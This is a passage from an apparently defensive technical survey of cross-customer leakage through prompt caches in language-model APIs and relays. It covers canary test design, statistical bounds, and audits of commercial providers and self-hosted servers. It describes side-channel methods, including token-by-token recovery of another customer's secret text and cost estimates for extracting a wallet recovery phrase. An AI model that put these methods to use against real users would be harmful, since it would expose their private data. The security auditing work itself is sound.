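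They pair this with hypothetical information, the amount that would leak if the model were exactly right. CESCA Lab describes it as an upper bound on mutual information, but this is not true for every model. In the example, a tester who assumed 1% errors would get 0.92 bits, which is above the true leakage, but one who assumed 20% would get 0.28, which is below it. A model built by counting outcomes gives an upper bound on average, because chance differences inflate it. Even then, the bound covers only the observations the tester recorded. If *X* is the secret, *Y* the delay of the probe and *Z* the delays of other requests, then

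*I*(*X*;*Y*, *Z*) ≥ *I*(*X*;*Y*)

and no amount of data about *Y* alone shows how large the left side is.

This difficulty also arises outside timing. Boreale and Paolini (2014), in *On Formally Bounding Information Leakage by Statistical Estimation*, studied deterministic programs that a tester can run but not inspect. They proved that without substantial prior knowledge of the outputs, no estimator can do significantly better than trying every input. The hard part is obtaining a tight upper bound. For example, if a tester has seen 100 different outputs, the program's capacity is at least 6.6 bits, but the program may produce thousands more outputs for inputs the tester has not tried.

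An upper bound therefore needs either a model of the whole system or a limit that the system enforces. For example, rounding the token counts in a usage report limits how much information the report can carry, however Bob and his accomplice encode it, but the provider needs another limit for timing. Sun and Xiao's proof, for one design that completely hides hits, covers everything a tenant observes, but it assumes that steps never exceed a fixed duration and that other requests in a batch do not affect an answer's content. Measurements can show that such an assumption is false, but they cannot prove that it always holds.

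### Drift and dependent measurements

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that measurements are independent and that conditions stay the same. On a live service, both assumptions can fail, and then even a lower bound may be wrong.

In Abu Bakar's experiments without workers, the 95% intervals for the average effect size were 0.92 to 1.33 in the first experiment, 0.71 to 0.85 in the second and 0.36 to 0.70 in the fourth. These intervals do not overlap, although the nominal condition was the same. Changes in real users' traffic are a likely reason. Each interval measures variation within one experiment and gives little information about what a tester would find on another day.

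Drift can also produce an apparent leak where none exists. Suppose a tester measures all the hits in the morning and all the misses in a busier afternoon. The misses will look slower even if the service has no cache. Shuffling the labels does not reveal the mistake, because each shuffled group mixes morning and afternoon measurements.

Abu Bakar addressed this in the sixth experiment by rotating through three levels of load. The results ranked the same as in the fifth experiment, which ran each level in its own block of time. However, every round ran the levels in the same order, so a level's position in the round could still have had a short-term effect. Sun and Xiao chose at random before each trial whether the text would be in the cache, so slow drift did not systematically favor either case. They also used new random text each time, which kept earlier trials from creating false hits.

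Dependence is a problem even without a trend. If one reply is slow because the server is busy, the next is likely to be slow too, so it adds little new information. Suppose the correlation between neighboring measurements is ρ, and it falls to ρ<sup>2</sup> at a distance of two, ρ<sup>3</sup> at three, and so on. In a long series, the variance of the average is then larger than for independent measurements by a factor of about

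(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

With ρ at 0.9, the factor is 19, so 1,000 measurements estimate the average only as precisely as about 53 independent ones would. A 95% confidence interval calculated as if the measurements were independent contains the true average only about 35% of the time.

*SILENT* describes a case in which an earlier tool had reported a timing leak in the encryption library mbedTLS, but the library's developers could not find a cause in the code. The measurements were strongly correlated, and a test that allowed for this found no leak in the same data. By its estimate, reliably detecting a leak of the reported size would have taken about 13 million measurements.

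The test in *SILENT* estimates how long the dependence between measurements lasts, then resamples blocks of consecutive measurements instead of single ones. This preserves the dependence within each block, which makes the estimated uncertainty more realistic. The test still assumes that the system behaves the same way throughout, and resampling measurements from a quiet night cannot show how the system behaves on a busy day.

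Dependence also affects predictions about repeated probes. In the fifth experiment, without workers, the cached request was faster in 69.5% of pairs. Abu Bakar calculated that a majority vote over nine pairs would be right 89.5% of the time, assuming independent errors. If a slowdown lasts for several pairs, those pairs may all be wrong together, and the vote will help less. But the vote ignores the size of each difference in delay, so an attacker who uses the actual delays might do better than 89.5%.

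## Designing a leakage test with canary data

A tester can avoid many of these difficulties by choosing what goes into the cache. The tester opens two accounts, one as Alice and one as Bob, and has Alice send a long random string that nobody has used before. If this string, called a canary, changes anything Bob receives, information has crossed from one account to the other.

When the test uses a canary, the tester knows the right answer in every trial, and a successful test exposes nobody's data. If it used a real document instead, a hit could come from any customer who had sent it, and a miss could mean that nobody had.

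Accidental matches between random canaries are too rare to matter. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used prompts made of random upper- and lower-case letters separated by spaces. The probability that two such prompts share their first 15 tokens is below 10<sup>−25</sup>. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) used standard identifiers with 122 random bits. They also searched for each new canary before the experiment began, to make sure it was not already there.

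The random part belongs at the start of the prompt. If the tester put a public agent prompt first and the canary after it, Bob could get a partial hit because another customer uses the same agent. Ordinary filler after the random part can bring the prompt up to the provider's minimum length.

### From training data to prompts

Canary testing comes from research on what models memorize in training. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a language model on it. They then calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers. The planted number was the most likely, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

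They measured memorization by exposure:

exposure = log<sub>2</sub> (number of candidates) − log<sub>2</sub> (rank of the canary)

A canary that ranks first among a billion candidates has an exposure of 29.9 bits. If training had no effect on the canary, its rank would be random, and the probability of an exposure of *k* bits or more would be at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. Testers still use this measure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), for example, uses it and points out that exposure depends on the set of candidates. A canary that ranks first among 1,024 candidates has an exposure of only 10 bits.

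A canary in a prompt is easier to test in most respects than one in training data. Training leaves a trace of varying strength, so the tester has to compare the canary with strings that were never planted, and a new trial may require training another model. A cache entry is either present or absent, and a new trial takes a few requests. The drawback is that Bob's probe creates its own cache entry, whereas querying a trained model does not change it.

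### Four requests per trial

In *KeyPooling*, Sun and colleagues build each trial from four requests and record how many cached tokens the service reports for each.

| Request | Expected count | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sends the canary | 0 | The canary is new |
| Bob sends the canary | 0 if isolated, *h* if shared | Whether Bob can reach Alice's entry |
| Alice repeats the canary | *h* | An entry formed and the service reports hits |
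| Bob sends an unrelated random string | 0 | The service does not report hits for everything |

The pattern [0, *h*, *h*, 0] shows a leak because Bob got a hit on a string that only Alice had sent and no hit on a string that nobody had sent. In one series of tests, the counts were [0, 1408, 1408, 0].

The pattern [0, 0, *h*, 0] is a controlled miss. The canary was in a cache and the service reported it to Alice, but Bob's request did not find it. If Alice's repeat also returns zero, Bob's zero is uninformative, because a service that had cached nothing would give the same result. Sun and colleagues class such a trial as inconclusive, as they do any trial in which the requests reached different models or one of them failed and had to be resent.

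The fourth request guards against background hits. On one commercial route, even requests with new strings showed about 160 cached tokens. A tester who sent only the first two requests could have mistaken this for a leak.

A controlled miss can still wrongly suggest that the two accounts are isolated. Suppose they share a cache, but Alice's first request fails to create an entry. Bob's request then misses and creates one, Alice's repeat hits Bob's entry, and the result is again [0, 0, *h*, 0]. The tester could rule this out by having Alice repeat the canary once before Bob sends it, as well as after. A miss is also evidence only that Bob cannot reach Alice's entries, and she may still be able to reach his.

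After detecting a leak, the tester still needs to find where the sharing happens. Customers of a relay might share a cache because the relay uses one set of credentials for all of them, or because the provider shares its cache with everyone. To find out which, the tester repeats the trial with separate credentials and changes nothing else. If Bob no longer gets a cache hit but Alice's repeat request still does, the shared credentials were the cause.

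### Contamination by the tester's own probes

Using a fresh canary in every trial prevents contamination in a yes/no test, but not in a test of whether Bob can recover an unknown text piece by piece. In that test, Bob has to try many continuations of the same opening, and each attempt leaves a cache entry. If he tries a wrong guess twice, it will look right the second time because it matches the entry from his first attempt.

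Sun and colleagues correct for this with a paired history. The tester prepares two long contexts of the same length that differ only in a block of random words at the beginning. Alice sends the first context followed by her secret, and only Bob sends the second. Bob tries every candidate after each context. His own probes should affect the cache in the same way for both contexts, so a difference between candidates that appears only after the first should come from Alice.

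In one test, Bob had four candidates for the next word. He sent each candidate twice after the second context, once to create an entry and once to read it, and the second request always gave 1,141 cached tokens. After Alice's context, the three wrong words gave 1,126 cached tokens and the right one gave 1,127. When the tester repeated the whole sequence without Alice's request, all four candidates gave the same count, so the extra token had come from her text.

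These controls require many requests. Each candidate takes three, and each position in the text takes four more for checks, so one choice among four words takes 16 requests, or 32 with the repetition. A real attacker who can tolerate occasional mistakes could use fewer, so the number of requests in a careful test is a poor guide to the number an attack would need.

### An exact match or a difference in timing

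Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama ran two experiments on llama.cpp that support different conclusions. In one, a client restored a conversation that another client had saved, and succeeded in all 200 trials. Recovering a random 122-bit string even once proves a leak, because nobody could guess the string. In the other experiment, they measured response times and found that every cached prompt was faster than every uncached one. A client can use this difference to confirm that a text it already has is cached, but not to recover a text it lacks.

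When the delays for cache hits and misses overlap, the evidence for a leak is statistical. Gu and colleagues ran 250 trials meant to produce hits and 250 meant to produce misses, in random order, and compared the delays. In each hit trial, one account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then another account sent a prompt with the same first 95%. Each miss trial used a new prompt.

Gu and colleagues then applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the share of hits and the share of misses that arrive within any given time. This gap is also the advantage that Bob's best single threshold would have had on the recorded delays. They reported caching only if a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 million tests. With 250 hits and 250 misses, the gap has to reach about 0.27, so the test would almost always miss a leak with an advantage of 0.1.

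Conversely, a statistical comparison can reveal an effect too weak for exact recovery. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. A canary that occurred 10,000 times reached an exposure of about 10 bits, meaning it was roughly a thousand times as likely as a random alternative. They still could not extract it from the model, so a test that looked only for verbatim output would have missed the effect.

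### From counts to bounds

Suppose Bob answers "cached" in 240 of 250 trials with a planted canary and in 10 of 250 trials without one. His observed advantage is 0.92, but some of that may be luck. An exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval contains the rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each rate, the tester finds that Bob's true positive rate is at least 92.8% and his false positive rate is at most 7.2%.

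Bob's advantage is therefore at least 0.85, with 95% confidence. The earlier relation between advantage and capacity then implies that the channel can carry at least 0.62 bits per probe.

If no trial shows a leak, the tester can limit how often this test would succeed. With a true success rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

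*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

or roughly 3/*n*. For 250 trials the limit is 1.2%. This is less reassuring than it may sound. At a rate of 1.2%, an attacker who tried the same thing on 100 separate documents would succeed at least once with a probability of 70%.

The limit also applies only to the path and method tested. If Bob read the cached-token count 250 times and got zero each time, the test has not measured leakage through delays, other requests in the queue, or another route to the same model.

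Only conclusive trials count toward *n*. If 100 of the 250 were inconclusive, the limit rises to 2.0%. The trials must also be independent, and they may not be if the tester uses the same two accounts each time. Suppose a relay permanently assigns each customer to one of ten shared credentials at random (an invented figure). There would be a 90% chance that Alice and Bob had different credentials, in which case all 250 trials would miss, even though every customer shares a cache with a tenth of the others. The tester would need many pairs of accounts. Sun and colleagues used a single pair in their survey of a large relay, and they acknowledge this limitation.

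Small experiments support only weak limits on the leak rate. After five misses in five trials, the usual two-sided interval still allows a rate of up to 52%. Comparing two configurations is more informative. If the tester assigns them at random, five trials each, and Bob gets five hits under one and none under the other, the probability of such a clean split by chance is 0.8%. With three trials per configuration, that probability is 10%, so a tester who plans only three cannot reach the usual 5% threshold.

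A tester who tries several methods and reports the best one also needs stricter limits. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of a privacy method called Private Evolution, sets its decision threshold on separate data before the final evaluation. It then divides a total error of 5% among 20 limits, four for each of five canaries, which leaves 0.25% per limit. At that level, 250 trials without a leak would give a limit of 2.4%, twice the earlier figure.

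The result also depends on what counts as one trial. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted canaries in synthetic conversations, grouped the conversations by topic, and published a summary of each group that quoted a few of its conversations. Of the 1,835 planted canaries, 51 (2.8%) appeared in a summary, a rate that describes the risk to a single conversation. But 50 of the 52 groups with a canary (96%) leaked at least one, so the summaries of these groups were rarely safe to publish.

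### Many canaries at once

Researchers have developed much of the theory of canary tests for auditing differential privacy. An algorithm is differentially private at level ε if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>, apart from a small allowance δ. A mathematical proof gives an upper bound on ε, and an audit with canaries gives a lower bound. If *t* is the lower limit on the true positive rate and *f* the upper limit on the false positive rate, then, leaving δ aside,

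ε ≥ ln (*t* / *f*)

With a detection rate of 92.8% and a false-alarm rate of 7.2%, ε is at least 2.55. The raw rates of 96% and 4% would have given a lower bound of 3.18. If there had been no false alarms, the raw rates would have given an infinite bound, even with very few trials.

This approach used to require training a model hundreds of times. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced the many runs with many canaries. The auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains one model, and guesses the result of each toss. If the algorithm is private at level ε, each guess is right with probability at most

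*e*<sup>ε</sup> / (*e*<sup>ε</sup> + 1)

which is 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. Steinke and colleagues proved that the number of correct guesses then tends to be no higher than if the guesses were independent with this probability, again apart from δ. More correct guesses than that would allow show that ε is larger.

In one experiment with an image classifier, the audit showed that ε was at least 1.8, and the proof guaranteed that it was at most 4. The true value could be anywhere in that range, so the gap may come from a weak audit or from a loose upper bound in the proof. The number of canaries also limits the lower bound an audit can establish. Even if every guess is right, an audit with 100 canaries can show only that ε is at least 3.5, and one with 1,000 canaries can show only that it is at least 5.8.

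The same design would help with a prompt cache, even though the service offers no guarantee about ε. The tester tosses a coin for each of 1,000 canaries. If it lands heads, Alice sends the canary, and if it lands tails, she sends a different random string of the same length. Bob then probes for all 1,000 canaries and guesses each toss. If the service leaks nothing about the content of Alice's requests, Bob will guess about half the tosses correctly, and the probability of 527 or more correct guesses is less than 5%. This holds even if the delays drift or depend on one another, because the coin tosses are independent. The usual intervals for the size of the leak still require independent trials.

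However, canaries can interfere with one another when there are many of them. In training, each canary can make the others harder to detect, so Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, choose canaries that are easy to detect but affect one another as little as possible. In a cache, the equivalent problem would be lack of space, since 1,000 canaries of 1,024 tokens each take up more than a million tokens and may evict one another.

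Other work tries to get more from a single run. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) treats each canary as one bit sent through a noisy channel and obtains stronger lower bounds than Steinke and colleagues on common algorithms. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) uses the distribution of the canaries' scores instead of reducing each score to a guess. A cache test can also be treated as a channel. Because the tester controls both accounts, Alice acts as a cooperating sender, so the test may measure more leakage than an ordinary victim would produce.

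#### Canaries in a model's context

*ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) audits prompts instead of training. It studies services that put private examples, such as patient records, into the prompt to show the model how to do a task. Each run had a one-half probability of including a canary in place of one example. The researchers sent a question designed to reveal the canary and judged from the answer whether it was there. The information leaks through the model's answer, not through a cache.

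They compared random hexadecimal strings, rare words, and false statements, such as that the sun rises in the west, as canaries. They also tried several ways of asking, because a canary is of little use if the question doesn't elicit it. Hexadecimal strings worked well with most models, whether the question repeated the canary's input and asked for the matching label or told the model to give a certain answer if the string was present. When the defense had a formal guarantee, the measured leakage rose with the guarantee's ε, as it should.

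Choi and colleagues look for the worst case because, they argue, an audit with typical examples can underestimate the danger to an unusual one. But they also chose the best threshold for each value of ε, and if they used the same runs to choose the threshold and to measure accuracy, the measured accuracy will be somewhat too high.

### How well a canary represents real text

Random strings are not a fair substitute for private text in tests of leakage from training, because models learn the two differently. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, adapted a 12-billion-parameter model to a collection of company emails in which they had planted several kinds of canary. Unless each canary appeared 30 times, strings of random tokens were harder to detect than unusual texts written by a language model. Their method adjusted only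 a small set of added weights, which may not be enough to learn text so different from ordinary language. If they had used only random strings, they would have underestimated the leakage.

A prefix cache stores random text as readily as real prose, so a canary's wording matters less there. But a semantic cache also responds to similar questions, and a random canary can't test for this because it doesn't resemble any other text. Real text is also easier to guess. In local simulations with real conversations, Sun and colleagues gave an attacker 3,000 guesses at the opening, up to the ninth token. The attacker recovered it in 18.9% of cases, and in 64.5% when one starting token was known, whereas guessing nine random tokens this way would be infeasible.

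Defenses that look for sensitive text can increase the difference. A random string looks like a password, so a filter may isolate it but still share a confidential paragraph. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta tested a defense that suppressed small groups and deleted email addresses, phone numbers and strings that looked like the canaries. No canary leaked with this defense in place. But Mehta acknowledges that such patterns miss people identified by description, such as by city, job and a recent post. The result shows that the filter recognized the canaries, but gives little evidence about whether such descriptions would leak.

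A canary test can also overstate the risk, because the tester's Bob has an exact copy of Alice's text and usually sends it soon after she does, while the cache entry is still fresh. A real attacker may have an older draft of her contract, and a single changed word near the beginning would end the match. Such mismatches are less of a problem for an attacker guessing the instructions that software agents put in front of every request. Of the 17 public examples that Sun and colleagues collected, 15 contained nothing that varies between users, such as a date or a folder name. In the other two, the first such detail came after more than 98% of the text.

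## What canary tests have found on commercial services

In 2024, canary tests found several providers sharing one cache among all their customers. Later tests suggest that the large providers now give each account a separate cache, but customers who reach them through a relay often lose that protection.

### Shared caches in 2024

Gu and colleagues audited 17 providers in September and early October 2024 with the timing test described earlier. They first sent each prompt 25 times from one account and checked whether repeats got faster replies. If they did, the team changed the last 5% of the prompt and tested for hits within one account, then between accounts in the same organization where possible, and finally between unrelated accounts.

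Canary tests detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), one customer's prompt could speed up a reply to an unrelated customer. The eighth, Anthropic, shared its cache only within an organization.

OpenAI was among the seven because of an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. When OpenAI announced prompt caching, it said that organizations did not share caches, and the audit confirmed this for the chat model GPT-4o mini.

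A single delay was often enough to guess fairly well whether a request had hit the cache. Gu and colleagues scored each service by average precision, where random guessing would get about 0.5 and perfect separation of hits from misses would get 1. Most services scored around 0.8. The fastest replies were almost certainly hits, but many requests that were supposed to hit the cache had delays like those of misses, perhaps partly because some reached a server that did not hold the entry.

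The audit gives much less information about the other nine providers, because they did not pass the first step. For DeepSeek, one of the nine, usage reports confirmed that the repeated prompts were cache hits, but the delays for hits and misses did not differ significantly. Gu and colleagues used those reports to check that DeepSeek did not share cached prompts between users. At a provider without such reports, they could have missed a cache with an equally weak timing signal. Seven is therefore a lower bound on the number of providers that shared a cache globally.

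Gu and colleagues could not extract unknown text from any service because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. They did find that OpenAI's embedding model produced cache hits for prompts with the same beginning and different endings, which is possible only if each token's keys and values do not depend on later text. This suggested that the model had a decoder-only design, which OpenAI had not published. The embeddings also changed slightly on a hit, by about 0.0001 or less in each number, so a customer could in principle have recognized some hits without measuring time.

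In October 2024, Gu and colleagues notified every provider where they had detected caching and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the embedding model. The list of seven therefore describes these services only as they were in 2024.

### The same providers through OpenRouter

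Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested whether the relay OpenRouter could undo these fixes. OpenRouter gives its customers access to many providers and normally uses its own credentials with each, but customers can also supply their own provider keys.

Between 12 November and 8 December 2025, Fahey tested one model each from Groq, Fireworks and OpenAI. In every trial, the attacker's account first sent a new random prompt to measure a cache miss. The victim's account then sent another random prompt of 4,096 tokens, and the attacker's account sent one with the same first 3,891 tokens. Alternating misses and possible hits limited the effect of drift. Fahey ran 250 trials for each provider and route, once with a single account in both roles and once with two accounts.

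The table gives the results with two accounts. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a timing difference at least as large as the one measured. Fahey used the same threshold of 10<sup>−8</sup> as Gu and colleagues.

| Provider | Route | p-value | Sharing found by timing | Sharing found by usage report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | Direct | 0.008 | No | No |
| Groq | OpenRouter's credentials | 0.002 | No | Yes, in 100% of reported counts |
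| Groq | Own keys through OpenRouter | 0.69 | No | No |
| Fireworks | Direct | 0.61 | No | No counts available |
| Fireworks | OpenRouter's credentials | 4 × 10<sup>−15</sup> | Yes | No counts available |
| Fireworks | Own keys through OpenRouter | 0.61 | No | No |
| OpenAI | Direct | 0.69 | No | No |
| OpenAI | OpenRouter's credentials | 0.61 | No | Yes, in 4.8% of requests |
| OpenAI | Own keys through OpenRouter | 0.16 | No | No |

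None of the three providers showed cache sharing between accounts when accessed directly. Fireworks had shared its cache globally in 2024, so this is some evidence that it had fixed the problem. All three showed sharing when requests used OpenRouter's credentials, but not when customers used their own keys through OpenRouter.

#### Leaks that timing missed

Timing alone would have found only one of the three leaks. When Groq was accessed through OpenRouter, every usage report with a count showed the attacker reading the victim's entry, yet the delays did not come close to the threshold. Loosening the threshold to 1% would have caught this leak, but it would also have flagged direct access to Groq, where the usage reports showed no sharing.

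The single-account trials confirm that the timing test was weak. Caching worked in all nine combinations of provider and route, but timing revealed it in only four. In the other five, only the usage reports showed it. In one of the four, Groq's hits were unexpectedly slower than its misses, averaging 0.77 seconds compared with 0.46. The test Gu and colleagues used looked only for faster hits, so it would not have counted this difference as evidence of caching.

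Timing tests are still needed even where providers issue usage reports, because Fireworks generally returned no counts and timing was the only way to find its leak. A provider that removed the counts from its reports would make testing harder for honest auditors too.

OpenAI's 4.8% corresponds to 12 hits in 250 trials. Fahey's rule for usage reports required hits in more than half of the trials. He rightly treated the result as a leak anyway, because two random prompts of this length would not match by accident. The rate may be low because OpenRouter spread its requests over several OpenAI credentials, though Fahey did not test this. At that rate, a tester who stopped after ten trials would have had a 61% chance of seeing no hits.

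### Why pooled credentials defeat a provider's boundary

A relay forwards Alice's and Bob's requests with its own key, so the provider searches the same cache for both. Bob can therefore hit Alice's cache entry even if the provider perfectly enforces its boundary between customers.

Sun and colleagues tested this explanation at one provider without a relay. They varied whether two customers' requests had the same credential and the same value in an optional field that labels related requests. In 15 trials run in random order, the second customer's request hit the first customer's cache entry in all five trials where both the credential and the label matched, and in none of the ten where either differed. A relay that gives two customers the same credential and label therefore merges their caches.

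They then examined five open-source programs for running a relay: New API, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. By default, none of them chooses the provider credential based on the customer. When two customers shared a credential, all five allowed hits between those customers, with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. An operator can configure each program to reserve a credential for one customer.

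Buying more credentials does not help if the relay mixes customers across them. Three of the five programs choose a credential separately for each request. Suppose, for illustration, that a relay picks at random among ten credentials with separate caches. If Alice sends her contract once, Bob's probe has a 10% chance of reaching the cache that holds it. If she sends it ten times, about 6.5 of the ten caches will hold a copy on average, and his chance rises to about 65%. Credentials that belong to the same OpenAI organization share a single cache.

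Some relays buy access from other relays, and the second relay can also replace the label that identifies each customer. Sun and colleagues built a chain of two relays and found that Bob could hit Alice's cache entry when the second relay replaced the first relay's labels, but not when it kept them. Knowing which program a relay runs is not enough to tell whether its customers share a cache. Within a single copy of Sub2API, requests through the general OpenAI interface shared a cache, while those through the Grok interface did not.

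Willison (2026) summarizes an investigation by Matt Lenhard into a market, mostly in China, that sells discounted model access by pooling API keys from various sources. The resellers mostly use One API and its more actively developed offshoot, New API. Some relays redistribute consumer subscriptions instead of API access. According to Sun and colleagues, subscription credentials offer no workspaces or projects, so even a careful operator cannot use those features to separate customers who share a subscription.

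### How much of OpenRouter's traffic is affected

To find out how common the problem was, Sun and colleagues selected models from OpenRouter's daily rankings of the 50 most used models from 26 July to 1 August 2026. In these rankings, 28 closed chat models qualified for the study, and the researchers fixed this list before looking at any cache results.

| Result of the four-request test | Models |
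|---|---|
| Hits between accounts on at least one route | 12 |
| No hit between accounts on the route tested | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 11 |
| Not tested | 4 |

The 12 models with hits between accounts carried 33.7% of the tokens processed by the 28, or 7.1% of all tokens on OpenRouter. These figures measure the models' popularity, not the share of requests that another customer could detect, because a model counts as positive if a single route leaked between one pair of accounts, and some of its traffic may use other routes or customers' own keys. More than 12 models could be affected, since nearly half of the tests were inconclusive.

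Sun and colleagues also checked, on one route, whether the sharing came from OpenRouter's credentials or from the provider. The second account got a hit in five of five trials with OpenRouter's credentials and in none of five with separate keys, which agrees with Fahey. They did not repeat this comparison for each model, so the cause is less certain for the rest.

Reading usage reports made this survey cheap. The retained OpenRouter tests, including corrected and repeated ones, took 156 requests and cost about 66 cents in total. A single timing test by Gu and colleagues, with 25 priming requests per trial, used about 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

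In the relay data that Sun and colleagues collected, which included 151 hits and 229 misses, delay distinguished hits from misses barely better than chance. However, they timed the whole response rather than its first token, so a test designed for timing might have done better.

#### Other relays

Sun and colleagues also found four independent relays that ran New API or Sub2API and allowed a test with two accounts. Three leaked. At the fourth, one account could not reach the other's entries, and the reverse test was inconclusive. Two more relays, whose software the researchers could not identify, leaked in both directions.

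On the two relays that ran Sub2API, Bob got a hit in only two of nine valid trials on one and one of eight on the other. If these rates are typical, a single trial would miss the leak about 80% to 90% of the time. Ordinary customers might never notice the leak, but an attacker with a list of texts to check could still get hits on some of them.

### Recovering a text the attacker did not have

In the tests described so far, the attacker already had the text and wanted to know whether somebody had sent it. On one commercial relay, Sun and colleagues also recovered a text the attacker did not have. The victim's account sent a long known passage followed by eight secret words, each chosen from the same four possibilities, which gave 65,536 possible sequences, or 16 bits.

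The attacker used the paired contexts described earlier to identify one word at a time on the relay's route to a Grok model. All eight choices were correct. Random guessing would get all eight right once in 65,536 attempts on average.

The whole experiment took 258 requests and less than a minute. The attack and its checks used 128 of those requests, a rate of an eighth of a bit per request. Without the checks, an attacker could have tested each of the 32 candidates once, for half a bit per request. Both rates are far below the ten bits that an exact usage report could carry between cooperating customers, because most requests tested a wrong word.

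The result proves that recovery was possible on that route at that time, but the conditions were favorable. The attacker knew the passage and the four candidates, and each candidate was a single token. In two further runs with eight candidates per position, the right word stood out at all seven positions that the researchers could evaluate. Unstable routing ended both runs before the number of candidates became a problem, when a request for one of the wrong words failed to hit even the known passage.

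A realistic secret might be a recovery phrase for a cryptocurrency wallet, which is 12 words from a public list of 2,048. Sun and colleagues calculate that recovering one with all their checks would take 136,034 requests. Testing each candidate only once would take 22,656 requests, or about six hours at 60 requests a minute. The phrase would have to stay in the cache and the route would have to stay stable throughout.

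Their local simulations also show that the attack depends heavily on exact token counts. It recovered all 16 test phrases when counts came in steps of one token, but with steps of two tokens it identified only about half of the words and completed no phrase.

### Servers that people run themselves

In a September 2026 study, Ibrahim and colleagues examined software that individuals and small organizations use to run models on their own machines. They tested only servers they controlled, so their results do not describe any commercial provider. The software can still serve several clients at once. On 4 July 2026, the researchers counted 1,221 llama.cpp servers and 32,723 servers running Ollama, another popular program, that anyone could reach over the internet. They did not attack any of these servers.

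An optional llama.cpp feature saves a conversation's state in a numbered slot. The server checked that a client had a valid key, but not that the slot belonged to that client, so one client could restore another's conversation in all 200 trials.

The researchers then asked each model to continue the restored conversation. The models revealed the canary, a random identifier planted in the conversation, in 126 of the 200 trials. Gemma and Qwen revealed it every time, Nemotron in half of its trials, and Phi-4 in only one of 50. Someone who tested only Phi-4 and searched its answers for the canary would have estimated a leak rate of 2%, although the whole conversation had reached the other client in every trial.

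Timing distinguished hits from misses much better on these servers than on commercial ones. With Gemma, the first token took 0.3 seconds on a hit and 3 seconds on a miss. Hits and misses stayed fully separate over an internet connection with a 78-millisecond round trip. They also stayed fully separate in a simulation that added random network delays with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. A small server doing nothing else is close to the best case for an attacker, so these results don't contradict the weak timing signals at Groq and OpenAI.

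The canaries also appeared outside the cache. LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, wrote them in plain text to a log file, where they remained for days. Turning off one setting stopped this. The researchers found no such copies from Ollama.

llama.cpp's memory still contained the prompts of 11 out of 12 earlier clients. An attacker would need access to the machine to read them. A patch that erased some of the data reduced the recovered text by 69%, measured in bytes, but the prompts of the same 11 clients were still there.

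Ibrahim and colleagues reported the flaws to the developers but do not mention any fixes.

### Where providers draw the boundary now

The table shows which requests can share a cache, according to the providers' documentation. The entry for OpenAI comes from its guide as of November 2026. The others come from documentation that Sun and colleagues reviewed in August, except for Google's description of Claude.

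| Service | Requests that can share a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Same organization and same processing region |
| Claude through Anthropic's own API | Same workspace |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock | Same organization |
| Claude through Google Cloud | Same organization according to Anthropic, same project according to Google |
| Gemini | Same project |

The disagreement about Claude on Google Cloud matters to companies that use separate projects to keep their departments apart. Google Cloud states that other projects cannot use a project's cache. Anthropic now lists two versions of the service, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google, so the two companies' descriptions may refer to different products. A customer can find out whether its projects share a cache by running a canary test between two of them.

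Direct tests since 2025 mostly support the isolation that providers document. The one possible exception is a provider that Sun and colleagues do not name. Two teams there used the same conversation identifier, and a request from one team showed 832 more cached tokens than the usual background of 128. The researchers did not repeat the test with different identifiers, so they do not claim that the shared identifier caused the hit. No valid test of Gemini's automatic cache showed hits between customers, even through relays.

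What Bob can learn inside a boundary also depends on when the service creates a cache entry and how long the entry lasts. Anthropic's standard interface caches a prompt only if the request enables caching, and keeps the entry for five minutes or an hour after its last use. OpenAI caches automatically. For GPT-5.6 and later models, it sets a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes, or 12 hours if the customer pays more, so Bob may have much longer to probe.

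OpenAI also matches prompts differently for these newer models. By default, it saves a prompt only up to the end of the latest user message or tool result. If Alice puts her contract and her question in one message, the entry ends after her question, and Bob gets no hit when he asks something else about the same contract. He also cannot guess the contents of a message one token at a time. OpenAI presents these rules as a way to manage costs, but they should also make probing harder. Alice's contract is still exposed if she sends it first as a separate message or marks its end as a point to cache.

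OpenAI has also changed its advice to businesses that serve several customers through one account. Sun and colleagues report that in August, OpenAI's documentation described an optional field, the prompt cache key, as a way to influence routing and hit rates. By November, the guide recommended a separate key for each customer, partly to "help prevent cache-hit probing across users". This addresses the weakness found in the relay audits, although the guide does not mention them. The protection is optional, and OpenAI does not describe it as a guarantee. The relay also has to set the key itself, because Bob may be able to copy Alice's key if he can choose his own.

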